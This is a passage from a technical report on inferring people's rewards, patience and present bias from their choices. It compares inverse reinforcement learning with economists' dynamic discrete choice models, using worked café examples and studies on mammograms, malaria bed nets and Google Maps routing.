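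Testing a different delay would reveal the mistake. If the benefit came after two steps, the second person would value the deal at 2.4 and accept it 92% of the time, but the researcher would expect a value of 3.1 and a rate of 96%. Adding more people can also help, because each adds a whole policy to explain but only one new unknown. In experiments by Yao and colleagues with more than two people, usually only a small set of discount factors was compatible with any reward.

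One of the two algorithms tries many combinations of discount factors. For each combination, it searches for a reward that makes everyone's behaviour optimal, favouring rewards under which the chosen actions are better than the alternatives by a clear margin. A simpler version sometimes gave the same discount factor to people who behaved differently. With a shared reward, that could be right only if the actions on which they differed were equally good.

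The method depends on people wanting the same thing. Kim and colleagues made the weaker assumption that one person's reward stays the same whatever her planning depth. Yao and colleagues give the example of intensive care, where some doctors take patients off a ventilator sooner than others. In their model, the faster doctors care more about immediate changes in the patient's condition. But a doctor might also act early because she worries more about the harm a ventilator does over time. The program would classify her as impatient even though she is thinking further ahead than the others.

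## Field data on people's own choices

Economists have estimated preferences from real decisions since the 1980s, in a field called dynamic discrete choice. An early study by John Rust, in 1987, examined when to replace bus engines. The usual aim is to predict how people would respond to an untried policy. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data are little help in predicting the effects of a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study that inferred Danish drivers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate alternatives. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most people, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Such a forecast can be wrong if the inferred preferences fit past behaviour but aren't people's actual preferences.

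### Tastes instead of mistakes

In these models, the person picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + ε(a)

Here ε(a) stands for the tastes that only the person choosing can see. If these tastes are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the Boltzmann formula gives the exact probability of each action. A high β then means the unobserved tastes are small, whereas in most IRL work it means the person is careful.

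The match extends to planning over time. In the Bellman equation at the start of this report, the value of a state is the highest Q available there. Economists replace it with

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

which is higher, because the person will be able to choose whatever appeals to her on the day. Maximum-entropy IRL, a widely used family of methods, has the same equation. It arrives there by giving people a direct preference for varied behaviour, and Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why anyone should have one.

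The interpretation doesn't change the predicted choices, but it matters for anyone trying to help. Suppose that, with β = 1, Ida chooses each day between a salad worth 1 to her and a burger worth −1. She has the burger 12% of the time. If those are mistakes, her average reward is 0.76, and it would rise to 1 if her canteen stopped selling burgers. If she has a burger only on days when she really wants one, her average reward is 1.13, and it would fall to 1 without burgers.

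### Why choices do not reveal patience

A hypothetical two-period example shows why economists cannot simply estimate the discount factor γ along with the rewards. A café's loyalty scheme ends tomorrow. Customers one stamp short of a full card get a voucher for tomorrow if they buy a coffee today. Tomorrow, customers come in 90% of the time if they have a voucher and 50% of the time if they don't.

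Since tomorrow is the last day, nobody needs to plan beyond it. If staying away has a reward of 0 and β = 1, the formula for V becomes

V = −log P(stay away)

Tomorrow is therefore worth 2.30 with a voucher and 0.69 without one, so the voucher adds 1.61. Today, 60% of the customers who are one stamp short buy a coffee. The logarithm of the odds is 0.41, which gives

R + γ × 1.61 = 0.41

where R is the reward of buying a coffee today, including the cost of paying for it. This is one equation with two unknowns. Perhaps the customers ignore tomorrow and think the coffee is worth its price, or perhaps they are patient and buy a coffee they would not otherwise want in order to get the voucher.

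Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, cite proofs by Rust (1994) and by Magnac and Thesmar (2002) that no amount of choice data can identify the discount factor without further restrictions. For any discount factor, some reward function fits the choices perfectly, even if the researcher fixes the reward of one action in every state. Many researchers therefore assume a plausible value, such as 0.95.

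A researcher can instead estimate γ with an exclusion restriction, which requires a variable that affects future rewards but not today's. In the café, the number of stamps on a customer's card could be such a variable. Customers with nearly empty cards cannot earn a voucher in time, but their coffee tastes and costs the same as everyone else's. If 30% of them buy a coffee, then R = −0.85, and the equation gives γ = 0.78.

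| Assumed γ | R that fits the customers one stamp short | Predicted purchases, one stamp short | Predicted purchases, nearly empty card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | −0.40 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.78 | −0.85 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.95 | −1.12 | 60% | 25% |

The answer depends on the restriction being true. People with nearly full cards have bought a lot of coffee and may like it more than other customers do. If buying a coffee is worth 0.5 more to them, the true γ is 0.47.

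Abbring and Daljord discuss American drug insurance under which patients paid 25% of their costs until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and then paid the full cost up to a higher limit. A patient who starts buying fewer drugs shortly before reaching $2,510 is looking ahead, since the price she pays has not changed yet, whereas a patient who ignores the future would cut back only after passing the threshold.

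With more than two periods, an exclusion restriction may leave several possible values of the discount factor γ, because the value of the future also depends on γ. Abbring and Daljord constructed a case with three states and two actions in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same choices equally well. This can happen because an impatient person facing a large change in future value can respond as much as a patient person facing a small one. Abbring and Daljord also proved that the number of possible discount factors is finite once values very close to 1 are excluded. Some problems have only one possible discount factor, such as those in which a later action can wipe out the effects of today's choice.

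### Separating impatience from present bias

Present bias adds another unknown. Economists usually represent it with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives rewards on successive steps the weights

1, mγ, mγ², mγ³, …

The present-bias factor m, which economists normally write as β, lowers the weight of everything after the present. A person with m = 1 discounts exponentially. The café data cover only one step of delay, so they determine only the product mγ. A value of 0.78 could mean that customers are impatient, with m = 1 and γ = 0.78, or that they are patient but present-biased, with m = 0.8 and γ = 0.97.

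Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, studied whether m and γ can be distinguished using longer records of sophisticated people's choices. Without restrictions, every combination of m and γ fits the choices. With two suitable exclusion restrictions, only a finite number of combinations remain. But in a simulated three-period problem with a single correct answer in principle, they could estimate only the product mγ precisely, not m or γ separately, because the two factors have nearly interchangeable effects in the equations.

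They conclude that exclusion restrictions do not capture the distinctive feature of present bias, which is that people reverse their preferences as a reward gets closer. They think studying whether people choose to restrict their future choices, for example by locking up their savings, may be more promising. As far as they knew, nobody had yet formally used such choices to identify a model of this kind.

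Earlier estimates of present bias relied on assumptions about the exact form of rewards and other parts of the model. Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, summarise several. A study of never-married mothers' choices about work and welfare estimated m at 0.34 and γ at 0.88, so a reward a year away counted for 30% of its value. Another used savings and credit-card debt to estimate a discount rate of 48.5% a year in the short term and 4.3% in the long term. A study of unemployed low-wage workers estimated a one-year discount rate of about 149%, but the results were sensitive to the assumed distribution of wage offers.

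### Why women skip mammograms

Fang and Wang wanted to estimate present bias with fewer such assumptions and to find out whether people foresee it. They used 12,307 observations of 7,021 American women aged 51 to 64, none of whom had a cancer diagnosis. Each observation combines two interviews about two years apart. The woman had had a mammogram in 76% of observations.

In Fang and Wang's model, a mammogram has an immediate cost, which they interpret as mostly psychological and physical, and lowers the risk of death or poor health two years later. Today's reward from having one depends only on the woman's health and income. The exclusion variables are her age, race, education, marital status and insurance, her mother's education, and whether her mother lived past 70. Fang and Wang assume that these affect the woman's future health, income or survival but not how she feels about having a mammogram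 today. They then repeated the analysis using information about the woman's father instead of her mother.

| | Using mothers | Using fathers |
|---|---|---|
| Present-bias factor m | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| The m that women expect to have in future | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Discount factor γ over two years | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Share having a mammogram, according to the model | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| Predicted share if women foresaw their present bias | 78.0% | 78.7% |
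| Predicted share if they had no present bias | 82.0% | 81.0% |

According to these estimates, women are present-biased and almost completely naive about it. Removing the bias would lead about a quarter of the women who skip mammograms to have one under the first version of the model, and about a seventh under the second. Most would therefore still skip mammograms without present bias.

Several of the exclusion variables are doubtful. Insurance can change what a woman pays for a mammogram today, and a woman whose mother died young may find the test more frightening. Having a long-lived mother lowered a woman's own risk of death about as much as having a long-lived father did, yet women with long-lived mothers were less likely to have mammograms and women with long-lived fathers were more likely to. Both differences are small and only moderately certain, but if they are real, it is hard to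 see how the effect on survival alone could explain them.

Fang and Wang also tested their method on simulated people with m = 0.6. The estimates of m had a standard deviation of 0.16 with 12,500 observations, about as many as in the real data, and 0.05 with 240,000.

### A proof about almost nothing

Fang and Wang (2015), who published the study in the *International Economic Review*, included a proposition that exclusion restrictions identify all the model's parameters "for almost all data sets" the model can generate. Abbring and Daljord (2019) replied in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* that the proposition is void and its proof incorrect and incomplete.

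The proposition holds for "almost all" data sets, which allows exceptions as long as they make up a negligible share of all conceivable data sets. But the model has more equations than unknowns, so the data sets it can generate are themselves a negligible share. They could all be exceptions, so the proof does not establish the result for any of them.

Abbring and Daljord illustrate this with two much simpler models. In one, two measurements equal an unknown number a, so any data the model can produce determine a. In the other, three measurements equal the sum a₁ + a₂, so the data never determine a₁ or a₂ separately. Both models meet Fang and Wang's definition of identification, although the second is never identified.

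The objection shows that the proof fails, but the parameters may still be identifiable. In their later paper with Iskhakov, Abbring and Daljord thought the mammography model might be identified. Identification would not make the estimates precise, given how poorly m and γ separated in their own simulations, or make the exclusion variables valid.

### Bed nets and what people expect of themselves

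Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2020), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, estimated how many people are time-inconsistent, using data from a health programme in rural Odisha, India, that provided insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria. According to a seminar report by NCID, a development research centre at the University of Navarra, the study covered five districts and looked at whether households bought nets and whether they later had them re-treated.

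These decisions are useful for studying present bias because a household can form an intention when it makes a purchase and abandon it later. Fang and Wang note that Mahajan and Tarozzi had discussed estimating present bias from people's expectations about their own future behaviour.

An invented example shows what such information can add, and how an offer of commitment can add more. Suppose re-treating a net takes an effort of 6 and brings a benefit of 10 one step later. When the time comes, a household with m = 0.5 and γ = 1 values the benefit at only 5, so it does not re-treat. On the day of purchase, however, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so re-treating is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2. A sophisticated household would pay up to 2 that day to make sure it re-treats later. The table also includes a household that has no present bias but finds re-treating more trouble.

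| Household | Expects to re-treat | Would pay to commit itself | Re-treats without a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias, effort of 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| No present bias, effort of 12 | No | No | No |
| Present-biased and naive, effort of 6 | Yes | No | No |
| Present-biased and sophisticated, effort of 6 | No | Yes | No |

The last column alone cannot distinguish three of the households. Asking them what they expect identifies the naive one, and offering a commitment distinguishes the other two from each other. The method still has to assume that nothing else changed. A household that planned to re-treat its net but ran out of money would look naive, and one that paid in advance only because it feared a price rise would look sophisticated.

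Mahajan and colleagues found that about two-thirds of their sample were time-inconsistent, and that both naive and sophisticated households were considerably present-biased. They estimated that the resulting under-investment in nets cost about four times the price of a net. They also proved that, under certain conditions, their data determine the share of each type and the preferences of time-consistent and sophisticated people. For fully or partly naive people, the data give only a range of possible preferences. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov note that such proofs for partly naive people depend on particular exclusion restrictions, and that their own approach does not readily extend to this group.

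### Assuming that people's beliefs are correct

Most of these studies also assume rational expectations, meaning that people know the true probabilities of what will follow each action. The researcher can then estimate the transition function T from the data and treat it as the person's belief. Without this assumption, the researcher can easily confuse beliefs with patience. If the café's customers see only an 80% chance that it will honour the voucher, they expect the voucher to add 0.8 × 1.61 = 1.29 to tomorrow's value. Their discount factor is then 0.97 instead of 0.78.

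The assumption is especially strong in the mammography study. In Fang and Wang's data, women who had a mammogram had about 40% lower odds of dying from any cause within two years, after allowing for health, income and the other variables. Fang and Wang cite a 35% reduction in breast cancer deaths from mammograms among women over 50. Breast cancer causes only some deaths, so the test cannot account for most of the difference. Women who have mammograms are probably healthier or more careful in other ways. But the model treats the whole difference as a benefit of the mammogram and assumes that women know about it. If they expect a much smaller benefit, the model will tend to overstate how short-sighted they are.

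Methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without estimating T, have the same problem. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume rational expectations. They learn what tends to follow each action from what really happened, without accounting for what the person believed would happen.

Researchers can instead assume a reward and infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game, then inferred what servers believe about the effects of serving in different directions. They attributed the servers' poor choices to distorted beliefs. Like Reddy and colleagues' work on Lunar Lander, this approach relies on a setting where the goal is obvious.

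A researcher can ask people what they expect without knowing their reward or assuming their beliefs are correct. If the café asked its customers about the voucher and they answered 80%, she could put that figure into the equation. She would have to assume that customers act on the probabilities they report, which is doubtful for someone who has never thought about the question. A survey also cannot cover every state and action in a large model, so it works best when a few beliefs matter most.

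### Route choice in Google Maps

The Google Maps study by Barnes and colleagues (2024) is far larger than any of these. Rawat and Rust report that the study's reward function has 360 million parameters and reflects how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Using it to recommend routes improved route quality worldwide by 16% to 24%. This is strong evidence that IRL can be useful in practice, but the inferred reward could still be wrong in several ways.

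The learned reward could differ from the true reward by the kind of undetectable change Φ described earlier. On a road map, for example, suppose we add 5 to the reward of every road into a particular junction and subtract 5 from every road out of it. If travellers do not discount future rewards, routes through the junction keep the same total. Every route that starts there loses 5 and every route that ends there gains 5, so the ranking of routes for any given trip stays the same.

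Rawat and Rust give a more extreme example, in which the inferred reward is simply the logarithm of how often people choose each action:

R̂(s, a) = log π(a | s)

With β = 1, this reward reproduces the observed behaviour exactly, whatever the true reward is. For the café's customers one stamp short, it gives −0.51 for buying a coffee and −0.92 for not buying one. The log-sum formula then gives every future state a value of 0, so planning ahead has no effect. If the café cancelled the vouchers, this reward function would predict that 60% of these customers still buy a coffee, while the estimates based on the exclusion restriction predict 30%.

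Even so, such a reward can answer some questions correctly. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, proved that it gives the right difference in value between any two policies if the environment and discount factor stay the same and people choose as the model assumes. Its errors add the same amount to the value of both policies, so they cancel. Recommending routes on existing roads is close to this kind of problem. Rawat and Rust think a study of taxi routes in Shanghai succeeded because a road reliably leads to the same place and because the study aimed to match the routes drivers took.

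Mistaken beliefs are a separate problem. Suppose a driver never uses a lane that would save her three minutes because she doesn't know it exists. A program that assumes she knows the road network infers that she dislikes the lane at least as much as a three-minute delay. It predicts her route correctly every day but would not recommend the lane, though she would probably be glad to hear of it. Data from more trips by drivers who don't know about the lane would only strengthen that inference.

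Predicting behaviour after the environment changes is a harder test. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which researchers estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. In one, from 2026, the researchers studied readers of serialised fiction. They assumed that leaving the story has a reward of 0, which let them separate the enjoyment of an episode from the wish to find out what happens next. A reward that only copied past choices would probably have failed such a test, as that kind of reward does when the café cancels its vouchers. But the test checks only predicted behaviour, so it cannot distinguish explanations that predict the same behaviour in both groups. If a reader buys another episode because she wrongly expects the story to improve, a model in which she enjoys the episodes could still correctly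 predict how she responds to a lower price.
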